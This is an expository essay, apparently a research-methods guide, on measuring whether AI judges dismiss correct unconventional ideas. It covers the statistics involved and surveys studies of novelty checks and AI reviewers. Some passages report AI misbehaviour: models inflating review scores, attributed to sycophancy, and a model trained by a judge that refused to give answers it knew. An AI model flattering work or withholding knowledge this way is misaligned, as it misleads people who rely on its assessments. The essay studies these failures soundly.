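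The benefit of using more than one judge depends on their errors being independent, and AI judges tend to make the same ones. Yue and Vance tested four judges from different companies. On one question set, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also warns that majority voting doesn't solve the problem in general, because the votes aren't independent. A second reader should therefore have a different background from the first. Someone from outside the field may be a good choice, since the medical researchers furthest from a proposal's topic scored it more generously.

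A judge's reported confidence doesn't reliably show which dismissals are doubtful, so it's hard to save work by reading only those. Most of Chen and colleagues' models reported lower confidence when they wrongly rejected something, but the model that made this mistake most often was about 94 percent confident in its wrongful rejections and 95 percent in its correct acceptances.

The tester could instead reread only the dismissals whose sole stated reason is that the idea is unproven. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about half the wrongful rejections that remained after labelling gave only that reason. Most of the others cited specific evidence against the recommendation, so this shortcut would have missed them.

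Radiologists once found that they disagreed about the same X-rays partly because some were stricter than others. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, they solved this by reading every image leniently first and then rereading the suspicious ones strictly. For research ideas, a quick, lenient reader would remove the hopeless cases before a strict judge read the rest. More correct ideas would get past the first reading, but a resistant second reader could still dismiss them.

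A resistant judge does more harm when its verdicts are used to train another AI system. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an AI judge's approval as the reward. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Afterwards, one of the models refused to give 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss. Capitals are much simpler than arguments, but a system trained by a judge that dismisses one kind of argument could plausibly learn to withhold such arguments.

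The judge can also be trained on the vindicated ideas, but it may learn to accept ideas whether or not they are correct. Suppose that after training, judge A accepts 38 of the 40 vindicated ideas and 34 of the 40 foils. The share of correct ideas it accepts has risen from 60 to 95 percent, but *d′* has fallen from 1.10 to about 0.6, which means the judge is now worse at telling correct ideas from foils.

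Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a similar effect in reverse among people who played games that teach them to spot fake news. Players became more likely to call any news item false, including true ones, and didn't get better at telling the two apart. Practice with feedback may work better. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that adding feedback exercises to such games improved players' discernment. By analogy, a judge in training should see foils as often as vindicated ideas and learn after each verdict which argument had the flaw and what it was.

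Training has worked only if *d′* rises on ideas the judge hasn't trained on. With few items, the tester can hold out one dispute, train the judge on the rest, test it on the held-out dispute, and repeat this for each dispute with a fresh copy of the judge. A vindicated idea and its foil must be held out together, because a judge that learned in training that the continents drifted can use that fact to reject the expanding Earth.

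## How many ideas the test needs

Well-documented cases are slow to find, and every safeguard removes some of them. In an invented example, a compiler starts with 200 stories of rejected ideas, and 80 have the documents the entry rule requires. The second compiler agrees about 50 of those, and 40 of the 50 have a fair foil. If the judge recognises half of the 40 and those are removed, 20 are left. A few dozen usable ideas is probably a realistic result of months of work.

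### The uncertainty in a small score

Suppose a judge accepts 12 of 20 vindicated ideas, or 60 percent. That is its acceptance rate on these 20 ideas, but testers usually want to know its rate across all ideas of this kind, and another 20 could have given a different score. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates these two quantities and notes that two AI models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces the mistake of confusing the two to a 1973 paper by Clark on psychologists who tested a few particular words and drew conclusions about language in general.

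*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an AI test as random draws from a larger, unseen population and calculates error bars from the normal distribution. This works well for thousands of questions, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that it fails for small sets. On a real test with 20 questions, some error bars extended past 100 percent, and others had zero width because a model had got every question right or every question wrong. In simulations with 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

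The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. If the judge accepts a share *p* of *n* ideas, the interval runs between these two values:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, *z* is 1.96. If a judge accepts 12 of 20 ideas, the interval is (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or about 39 to 78 percent. So the judge might dismiss most good new ideas or accept more than three quarters of them. If a judge accepts all 20, the interval is 84 to 100 percent.

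*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for sets of 15 to 100 items and advises against *bootstrap* intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the same data. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The judge in the earlier recognition example accepted 5 of 12 unrecognised ideas, which gives a Wilson interval of 19 to 68 percent.

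These intervals account only for chance in which ideas the tester drew, not for the possibility that revived ideas differ from the ones nobody revived.

### Finding a difference

To measure resistance, the tester compares one judge's verdicts on two separate groups of ideas, such as correct conventional ideas and correct unconventional ones. *Power* is the chance that the test will detect a difference that really exists, and testers often aim for 80 percent. If the true acceptance rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, each group needs about this many ideas:

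n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. For rates of 60 and 40 percent, the formula gives 97 ideas in each group. With only 20 in each, the test would detect a difference this large less than a quarter of the time. A null result from a test that small is therefore very weak evidence that the judge is fair to new ideas.

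Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. For rates of 60 and 50 percent, each group needs about 390 ideas.

### Paraphrases and related ideas

An AI model can turn 20 ideas into 100 items in a few minutes by writing five versions of each. But a judge who dismisses continental drift in one wording will probably dismiss it in the others. If *m* is the number of versions of each idea and *r* the correlation between verdicts on two versions of the same idea, the effective number of ideas is:

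total items / [1 + (m − 1)r]

With five versions of each idea and an *r* of 0.8, the 100 items are equivalent to 100/4.2, or about 24, separate ideas. Even with unlimited versions, the 20 original ideas would be equivalent to only 20/0.8, or 25.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Templates explained about three quarters of the variation in the mathematics problems, while in a set of programming tasks, the source software project typically explained only 3 or 4 percent. Because the share can differ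 this much, a tester should estimate *r* from trial verdicts instead of guessing it.

Verdicts on different ideas from the same dispute can be correlated too. A judge who distrusts arguments from fossils may dismiss several claims in the drift debate for that one reason. Liu and colleagues audited novelty checks with 400 machine-written ideas that later research partly bore out, but the ideas came from only 26 published papers. One check, CoI-Agent, wrongly rejected 15 of the ideas, 14 of them from a single paper. If the ideas are treated as independent, its error rate of 3.8 percent has a Wilson interval of 2.3 to 6.1 percent, but a different 26 papers could easily have produced a rate outside that range.

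Treating ideas from the same dispute as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A tester with time for 40 ideas should therefore take one from each of 40 disputes rather than four from each of ten.

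### Giving two judges the same ideas

Comparing two judges takes fewer ideas if both read the same ones, because an unusually hard idea then lowers both scores. Judges A and B from the scoring example accepted 24 and 32 of 40 vindicated ideas. If they had read different sets, the difference would be borderline significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.05 (the chance that equally lenient judges would differ by at least this much).

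Now suppose they read the same 40:

| | B accepts | B dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 23 | 1 |
| **A dismisses** | 9 | 7 |

McNemar's test uses only the ten ideas on which the judges disagree. If the judges were equally lenient, each disagreement would have an even chance of going either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen 2.1 percent of the time. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of the test for small sets. It counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which gives 1.2 percent.

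The gain depends on the judges finding the same ideas difficult. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on about 18 ideas, perhaps splitting 13 to 5, and the mid-p value would be about 0.06. McNemar's test shows only that B accepts more vindicated ideas. B also accepts more foils, so the judges here differ in their threshold for accepting ideas, not in their ability to tell vindicated ideas from foils.

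Testing two evaluators on the same items does not solve the problem of related ideas. Liu and colleagues compared their own novelty check with CoI-Agent on disguised papers. They had removed the originals from the comparison pool, so neither check had a reason to reject the disguised versions. Their check rejected 10 that CoI-Agent did not, and CoI-Agent rejected 23 that their check did not, for a *p*-value of 0.035. But each paper had four disguised versions, and when Liu and colleagues allowed for this, the *p*-value rose to between 0.07 and 0.09.

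Twenty matched pairs, each with a vindicated idea and a foil, can also often show that a decent judge isn't guessing. A judge with A's discrimination picks the right idea in about 78 percent of pairs. If the pairs are independent, that judge has about a 73 percent chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right, while a guesser has only a 2 percent chance. Twenty pairs can't rank two decent judges, because a score of 15 has an interval of 53 to 89 percent.

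### Asking for more judgments on each idea

An AI judge may accept an idea on one run and dismiss it on the next. Averaging several runs removes some of this noise, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which ideas are in the test. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, asking four times halves it, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. Under those conditions, a test of 20 ideas with four answers each is as precise as a test of 40 ideas with one answer each, and no number of repeats can make it more precise than a test of 60 ideas with one answer each. Repeats help less when the judge is more consistent.

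Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no can have a similar benefit, because a small shift between runs, such as from 0.45 to 0.55, could otherwise turn a no into a yes. Miller advises against setting the judge's temperature to zero to remove the noise. In one of his examples, doing so tripled the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

Recruiting more human judges is no substitute for testing more ideas. A hundred referees reading one idea would show precisely how referees treat that idea, but very little about how they treat other ideas.

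### Pooling results across fields

Suppose a tester has 20 ideas from geology and only five from medicine, and a judge accepts 14 of the geology ideas (70 percent) and one of the medical ideas (20 percent). Reporting the fields separately gives too much weight to a medical figure based on five ideas, while combining them hides any real difference between the fields.

A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. It treats the ideas as a sample from their field and the fields as a sample from some wider population. A common form is:

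log [p / (1 − p)] = judge + field + idea

Here *p* is the probability of acceptance, and the three terms represent the judge's general leniency, the field's effect and the idea's own effect. The Bayesian version starts with a range of plausible values for each term and uses the verdicts to update them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends such models for AI tests with fewer than 20 results per group, because each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a simpler version for repeated answers, in which each item has its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution.

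In the example, the overall acceptance rate is 15 of 25, or 60 percent. If the model gives that overall rate the same weight as ten extra ideas in each field, the estimates become:

- geology: (14 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 67 percent
- medicine: (1 + 6) / (5 + 10) = 47 percent

The medical estimate moves much further because it had less evidence behind it. This is sensible if the tester had no reason beforehand to expect the judge to treat medicine differently. If the judge does resist new medical ideas, pooling has hidden most of the evidence. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats how much to pool as a practical problem that still needs formal checks. A model can estimate the amount from how much the fields differ, but two or three fields provide little data for that estimate. The tester should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled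 estimates.

The evidence for these models is encouraging. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that their estimates of one effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups produced accurate intervals at every size, but it had an advantage because they had generated the data from that same model. More complicated methods aren't always better. For the difference between two judges on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, but Arawjo's later simulations favoured a simple formula by Bonett and Price.

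### A few verified ideas or thousands of citation labels

Citation counts could supply thousands of items, but a large sample doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose 60 percent of the papers labelled as successes are right, and so are 20 percent of those labelled as failures. Judge A, who accepts 60 percent of right ideas and 20 percent of wrong ones, would accept 44 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second. The gap between the two acceptance rates would be 16 points, whereas correct labels would give a gap of 40.

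With 2,000 papers in each group, the interval for that gap would be about 13 to 19 points, which excludes the true gap. Forty verified ideas of each kind would give a much wider interval, roughly 20 to 60 points, but it would include the true gap. The calculation also assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the judge. If the judge and the citing researchers both favour fashionable topics, the large set could make the judge look better than it is.

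An error rate like this is plausible for labels that nobody has checked. An AI model had labelled Liu and colleagues' 400 ideas as new at the time and partly borne out later. When people checked 45 of them against the earlier papers, they confirmed 28 as new. After adjusting for how the 45 were chosen, this suggests that about 60 percent of the 400 were new. Only one person checked each idea, so this estimate is uncertain too.

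*Prediction-powered inference*, which Arawjo uses to correct AI judges' scores with a small number of human ones, could combine citation labels with documented outcomes. Suppose a judge's verdicts match the citation labels for 58 percent of 2,000 papers. The tester picks 100 at random and documents what happened to each idea. In those 100, the verdicts match the citation labels 57 times and the documented outcomes 68 times. The citation labels understate the judge's accuracy by 11 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 papers is 58 + 11, or 69 percent.

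The method needs a random sample, so the tester can't use Wegener and the ulcer bacterium as the verified cases. Many randomly chosen papers will also have no clear outcome. Adding unverified labels helps moderately, even when they are fairly accurate. If they correlate with the truth at about 0.63, Arawjo's results suggest that each verified label becomes as useful as about one and a half verified labels alone. Below a correlation of about 0.45, the unverified labels aren't worth using.

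### Tuning on a tiny set

A tester who wants a more open-minded AI judge may try many prompts and keep the one with the best score. If the test has few ideas, that prompt may have won by luck. Suppose a judge guesses between the two ideas in each of 20 pairs, and does this under 20 different prompts. If its errors are independent across prompts, there is about a 70 percent chance that it gets 14 or more pairs right under at least one of them.

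The usual protection is to set aside some ideas that nobody uses until the prompt is final. Arawjo notes that systems for building AI judges rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to check it. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check afterwards by recalculating their results without the items they had used to choose a prompt and thresholds. Their tool wrongly rejected 0.7 percent of the remaining ideas, compared with 1.5 percent of the full set, so tuning doesn't seem to have inflated its measured accuracy.

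The tester has to hold out whole disputes, as when training a judge. Qiu first split the mathematics templates within each difficulty level, and later found that most of the original questions behind the smaller pilot set were also in the held-out set in different versions.

A tester with 60 ideas might tune the prompt on 30 and hold back the other 30 for testing. If there are only 20 ideas, the held-back portion would be too small to show much, so the tester would do better to use a prompt developed on other material and run the whole set once.

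### Registering the analysis in advance

When the set is small, reasonable choices made after seeing the results can also change the score substantially. If a judge accepts 12 of 20 ideas and the tester then removes two of the dismissed ideas because their wording seems unfair, the acceptance rate rises from 60 to 67 percent. The tester may be right about the wording, but might not have looked for faults in those ideas if the judge had accepted them.

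The tester can prevent much of this by publishing a dated plan before any judge sees an item. The plan should name the main comparison and say which answers count as acceptance, when to drop an item, how many times to ask each question and when to stop collecting verdicts. For an AI judge, it should also record the exact model and provider. When Liu and colleagues sent one prompt to the same model through a different provider, it wrongly rejected 27 of 150 ideas instead of 13.

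The tester can still explore the results in other ways, as long as they state in the report which analyses were added later. An unplanned finding is a good reason to collect new ideas and test the finding on them.

### What 20, 100 and 400 ideas can support

The sizes below count independent ideas of each kind, such as 20 correct conventional ideas and 20 correct unconventional ones:

| Ideas of each kind | Interval if the judge accepts 60% | Difference between groups the test would find 80% of the time |
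|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–78% | about 43 points |
| 100 | 50–69% | about 20 points |
| 400 | 55–65% | about 10 points |

With 20 correct ideas, a tester can report that the judge dismissed, for example, eight of them, and give the judge's reasons, which may be the most useful part. If each idea is paired with a matched foil, the tester may also be able to show that the judge does better than guessing. Showing that the judge resists new ideas would require a very large gap between the groups.

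With 100 vindicated ideas, the tester can detect strong resistance and compare judges who read the same items. If two judges disagree on only 20 of the ideas, and one accepts 15 of those while the other accepts 5, that is fairly good evidence that the first judge tends to accept more vindicated ideas. Results for single fields would still be rough.

With 400 ideas of each kind, the tester could report moderate resistance, or give separate results for four fields with 100 each. At two days per idea, documenting 400 vindicated ideas would take one person more than three years, before any work on foils or conventional ideas. A test of this size would probably still miss a gap of six points, the size of the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found at journals. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take about 1,100 ideas of each kind.

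## How AI judges have done on related tests

Nobody seems to have run the full test, so the evidence about AI judges comes from tests with other standards of correctness. In most of them, an idea counts as good if researchers later published something similar, cited it often or gave it a prize. These tests can still show whether a judge rejects too many ideas or too few, but a judge that fails one has not necessarily dismissed a true idea.

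### New ideas mistaken for old ones

Liu and colleagues audited seven existing novelty checks and one of their own, ClaimNov. A good check should reject copies of published papers and pass new ideas.

To make the copies, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite recent papers as proposals at four levels of disguise. If the mite theory of the dying pear trees were a published paper, the disguises might look like this:

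| Level | What changes | How the proposal might begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We did" becomes "we will" | We will test whether a mite carries the wilting disease from tree to tree. |
| 2 | All the wording | This project asks if a tiny arachnid is spreading the blight through orchards. |
| 3 | The motivation and the order of the points | Growers waste money on drainage. We will look for another cause, starting with trees on dry slopes. |
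| 4 | The theoretical starting point | Rumours pass between neighbours. Orchard diseases may do the same, with a mite as the messenger. |

For levels 3 and 4, the model also had to confirm that the core contribution was still present. Each check then compared the proposal with up to 20 published papers, including the original. Liu and colleagues repeated this without the original, in which case a good check should let the proposal through. For new ideas, they used the 400 machine-written ideas that later papers had at least partly confirmed.

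| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Most of the AI models recognized the disguised copies. CoI-Agent caught all of them at level 1 and 93 percent at level 4. ARC, which only compares words, caught 90 percent at level 1 and none at level 2. Rewording alone is therefore unlikely to keep an AI judge from recognizing a historical idea, although these judges were given the original.

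Some checks reject good ideas because of their rules. The filter by Si and colleagues compares a proposal with five similar papers, one at a time, and rejects it if any of them seems to share its problem and approach. This gives the filter five chances to reject a proposal by mistake. AI Scientist v1 searches for up to ten rounds and rejects any idea it has not decided about by then. By contrast, CoI-Agent rejects only ideas that come close to plagiarism.

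Three checks had no rule for rejecting, so Liu and colleagues set one. Under their rule, ScholarEval passed everything. With the best threshold for the same data, it would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5 percent of the new ideas. How strict a check appears can therefore depend on the threshold chosen.

The checks also differ in how well they tell new ideas from copies. If new ideas count as right and copies as wrong, CoI-Agent has a *d′* of about 3.6 and a strictness *c* near 0, while AI-Scientist-v2 has a *d′* of about 1.9 and a *c* of +0.7. AI-Scientist-v2 rejects more of the new ideas because it is both stricter and worse at distinguishing them from copies.

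These results don't show resistance to novelty, because a novelty check that mistakes a new idea for an old one may be reacting to whatever is familiar in it. To test this, Liu and colleagues rewrote 100 of the new ideas so that each also contained one contribution from an earlier paper. CoI-Agent passed 98 of the ideas before the change, but only 74 of those 98 afterwards. ClaimNov, which compares each claim separately, passed 99 before and 91 of those 99 afterwards. A researcher's idea is discarded either way, but the remedy for this mistake is to compare ideas with earlier work better, rather than to make the check more open to new ones.

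Some of the rejected "new" ideas may not have been new, since people confirmed only 28 of the 45 they examined as new. The harshest checks still wrongly rejected at least half of those 28. ResearchAgent rejected 27, Si and colleagues' filter 24, and AI-Scientist-v2 14. ClaimNov rejected two and CoI-Agent rejected none.

The people who examined the ideas judged the other 17 already done, but CoI-Agent rejected only two of them and ClaimNov rejected none, so these gentler checks seem too lenient. In another sample, a version of ClaimNov caught only one of nine machine-written ideas that people judged already done. The samples were small and partly chosen for being doubtful, but ClaimNov may be better at catching deliberate copies than looser, natural overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the ideas, disguised the papers and gave most of the verdicts, and AI judges may favour their own writing.

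### Rescuing papers that reviewers rejected

The papers in *ReviewGuard* are more like vindicated ideas, since experts did reject them. Among the rejected papers that later had a high impact, its AI reviewer rated 10.2 percent at 7 out of 10 or higher. The human reviewers' ratings had reached 7 for only 1.8 percent.

Choosing only rejected papers kept the human figure low. Even the most cited accepted papers averaged a rating of only about 6.5, so a paper rated 7 would usually be accepted.

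The developers began with Qwen2-7B, a small open model, and trained it to write reviews like those of human reviewers. This intermediate version already flagged 4.7 percent of the high-impact papers, more than twice the human figure. It may have been more generous than the reviewers it imitated, but the choice of papers would have favoured even a model that imitated them perfectly.

The developers then rewarded the model for predicting citations, using accepted papers. They set a target rating for each paper:

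target = citations / 5, up to a maximum of 10

The target rating was 4 for a paper with 20 citations and 10 for one with 50 or more. The reward fell by 1.8 for each point the model's rating was off target, and rose by 4 if the model gave at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. The human reviewers had a different task, advising a conference on which papers to accept.

The prompt also told the model that the paper had been rejected once, and described the reviewer as known for recognising important work despite an early rejection. In the historical test, this would be like telling the judge that experts once dismissed the idea and inviting it to disagree with them.

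Some of the improvement probably comes from the final model giving higher ratings in general. Its ratings for the thousand most cited of the rejected papers averaged 0.97 points above the human ones, and even the bottom hundred, with about six citations each, gained 0.31 points. The 10.2 percent counts only high-impact papers, so it doesn't measure how many low-impact papers the model would also have accepted.

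A tendency to give higher ratings can't explain the whole result, because adding a point to every rating leaves the papers in the same order. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with later citations, compared with 0.492 for the human ratings. Among accepted papers, the correlations were 0.427 for the model and 0.18 for the humans. The model therefore seems to predict citations better than reviewers' scores do, as expected, since it was trained on citations.

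The exact figures deserve some caution. *ReviewGuard* defines high-impact papers as the top 12 percent of rejected and later published papers, with at least 120 citations each. Twelve percent of the 2,365 papers would be 284, but the second hundred most-cited papers averaged only 47 citations. Two of *ReviewGuard*'s five examples of successful rescues received ratings of 6.3 and 5.8, below the cut-off of 7.

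Contamination may also have helped the model. The best-known rejected paper that it rated highly is MMBench, a test for AI models that handle images, which the ICLR conference rejected in 2024. Human reviewers gave the paper 5.25, the model gave it 7.70, and it has 1,618 citations. Qwen2 came out in 2024, so its training data may already have included papers that used MMBench.

*Pre-review to Peer review* compares how well human and AI scores pick out highly cited "hits". It reports how often a randomly chosen hit from the top 1 percent outscores a randomly chosen other paper, so guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 0.600, human reviewers 0.573, and a second AI model 0.526.

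This comparison is also unfair to the human reviewers because the set leaves out the papers they correctly marked down. The results combine the hits they missed with the ones they spotted, so a higher overall figure doesn't show that the AI model would have spotted the ones they missed.

### Generous scores, but less so for disruptive papers

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, nine open AI models gave much higher scores than human reviewers did. The models reviewed the full text of papers from a collection of about 28,000, and their average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. Human reviewers mostly gave scores between 3 and 7.

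The models' scores were least accurate for weak papers. When human reviewers had given a paper 3 or less, the models' scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average. When reviewers had given at least 7, they were off by about 1 point or less. A paper that reviewers scored at 2 might get a 7 from a model. The models' stated confidence was high whether or not their scores were close to the human ones, and giving them the full text instead of the abstract raised their confidence without making them much more accurate.

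*Pre-review to Peer review* suggests that sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to please, may make the models avoid low scores. If so, instructions can partly overcome it. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b how to use the scale and let it reason for longer, its average error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points. The improvement was greatest for papers that human reviewers had scored lowest.

The models' scores also tended to be lower for more disruptive papers. The *disruption index*, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on, as if the paper had replaced that work. Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated with this index at −0.21, compared with −0.09 for human scores.

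This may be the most direct sign in these tests that AI judges penalise unusual work more than people do, but it is weak. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores. The disruptive papers may have been worse on average, and the index doesn't measure whether a paper was right. The same model's scores correlated more strongly with citations over five years than human scores did, at 0.21 against 0.14. Both results could come from a preference for work that extends an active line of research.

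The models may also have memorized some of the outcomes. Only older papers have five years of citations, and a recent model's training data could easily include many of the papers that cite them.

The study's results on unusual combinations of references are harder to interpret. AI scores rose slightly with its measures of both novelty and conventionality, while human scores fell with both. In the usual version of both measures, higher numbers mean more ordinary combinations. If the researchers used that version, the AI models favoured ordinary work.

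### Predicting citations and awards

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tested whether AI models can predict which of two papers has more citations, a choice that requires no threshold. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had significantly more citations than the other. The model saw both titles and abstracts, and had to pick the more-cited paper again when the order was reversed, so guessing independently each time would succeed on about a quarter of the pairs.

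GPT-5.4 Thinking chose the more cited paper in 81.6 percent of the pairs. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on about 720,000 other pairs raised its accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. The trained model was about as accurate (83.1 percent) on papers from 2025, which were published after its training examples.

These are good results, but in a published example the judge mostly predicts popularity. A trained model compared a paper about a training algorithm with one about generating training data and chose the algorithm paper, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. It correctly predicted which paper would get more citations, but it didn't check whether either paper was right.

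The labels may also favour conventional papers, since novel papers tend to gather citations slowly and the 2025 papers had very little time to gather any. A judge that preferred the less novel paper could therefore score a few points higher.

Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward depended on how many comparisons it won. The second model could therefore learn the judge's systematic errors.

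Predicting prizes is harder. In *Proof of Time*, AI models with access to older papers and their awards had to predict which of four tiers a 2025 paper on language processing had reached, from the lowest tier of accepted papers to best paper. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the eleven models at 33.6 percent. GPT-5.2 was right 28.7 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 23.1 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never.

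Poor scientific judgement probably doesn't fully explain scores this low. Several models did even worse on older papers, although they might have seen the awards during training. GPT-5.2, for example, got only 3.5 percent of those right. Of the 1,759 runs analysed, 28.7 percent ended because the model used up its allowed steps without finishing, often after repeating itself. The accuracy figures also combine papers the models ranked too high with papers they ranked too low, so they don't show whether the models were too resistant or too lenient.

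### Ideas that sound new

AI judges can also overrate novelty. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 research ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, the model first searched papers from before June 2023. Jiang compared every idea with 27,589 papers from the next two and a half years. An idea scored well if a very similar paper had received many citations or appeared at a leading conference, and scored zero if no paper was similar enough. A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas without seeing these scores.

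Among the half of the ideas that began with a search, those the AI judge considered more novel tended to score lower for later impact, with a rank correlation of −0.29. For the other half the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance. The judge's overall ratings also predicted later impact poorly. The judge gave above-median ratings to 23 of the 59 ideas with above-median impact scores (39 percent) and to 60 of the other 141 (43 percent).

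Jiang describes those 60 ideas as grand but vague. One was a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents. The judge gave it 8 out of 10, but it matched no later paper. The good ideas that the judge underrated were usually narrow and technical. For example, the judge gave a below-median 7.33 to a plan for improving an image generator by working in stages, but a later paper on a very similar idea received 53 citations.

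But the scoring partly guarantees this result. An idea unlike anything published scores zero, whether it is empty or ahead of its time. Continental drift would probably have scored zero in 1915. Jiang acknowledges that the scoring could undervalue revolutionary ideas.

Qwen3, the judge, came out in 2025, so its training data may have included some of the papers that made an idea successful, but it didn't benefit from this advantage. Liu and colleagues also mention other research in which AI judges preferred machine-written research questions that experts rated lower. An overseer who relies on such a judge could approve the compelling but wrong work that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

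Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured novelty without asking a model for its opinion. *Perplexity* is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has *N* words, and the model gives word *i* a probability *pᵢ* after reading the words before it, then:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ]

A perplexity of 9 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words or parts of words. Zhang and Evans calculated perplexity for the abstracts of more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

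| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research articles | 9.2 |
| Papers that a panel of scientists called unsurprising | 9.1 |
| Papers that the panel called surprising | 13.2 |
| Papers in three year-end lists of notable science | 11.0 to 12.3 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.1 |

Perplexity matches the panel's judgments of what is surprising, but it doesn't distinguish celebrated work from retracted work. A judge that penalized or rewarded surprise would therefore treat both kinds of work the same way. In the natural and social sciences, surprising papers were also more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals.

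Human reviewers did not seem to penalize papers for being surprising. At AI conferences, they were less confident and tended to disagree more about surprising papers, but gave them slightly higher ratings on average. In the arts and humanities, however, the most prestigious journals published fewer surprising papers.

A tester could use perplexity to match each vindicated idea with a foil that is about equally surprising to an AI model. Perplexity could also help measure resistance. If a judge accepts fewer items as their perplexity rises, even among items with similarly rated evidence, the judge may be penalising unfamiliarity. Perplexity depends on wording, but probably not enough to ruin the comparison. When Zhang and Evans replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation.

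### Resistant, lenient or both

With ordinary instructions, AI judges mostly seem too lenient. Besides giving the inflated scores, they approved most of the unsound proposals in Ho and colleagues' test. But this leniency is easy to reverse. If we treat the human ratings as correct, the models' average approval rates imply a *c* of about −1.0. Under the stricter instructions, *c* rose to about +0.6 while *d′* fell from 0.8 to 0.5, so the models became much stricter but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The novelty checks likewise ranged from rejecting nothing to rejecting almost everything, although most used the same model.

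An AI judge's strictness is therefore at least partly the choice of whoever writes its instructions.

A lenient judge can still be unfair to unusual ideas if it gives them slightly lower scores. Suppose its scores for sound conventional papers average 8.5 and its scores for sound unconventional ones average 8.0, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

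| Cut-off | Conventional papers accepted | Unconventional papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 16% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 7, the judge accepts nearly every paper, so it seems to do little harm to unconventional ones. If a conference with few places raises the cut-off to 9, conventional papers are accepted at seven times the rate of unconventional ones. Testers should therefore check how a judge ranks ideas as well as how many it accepts.

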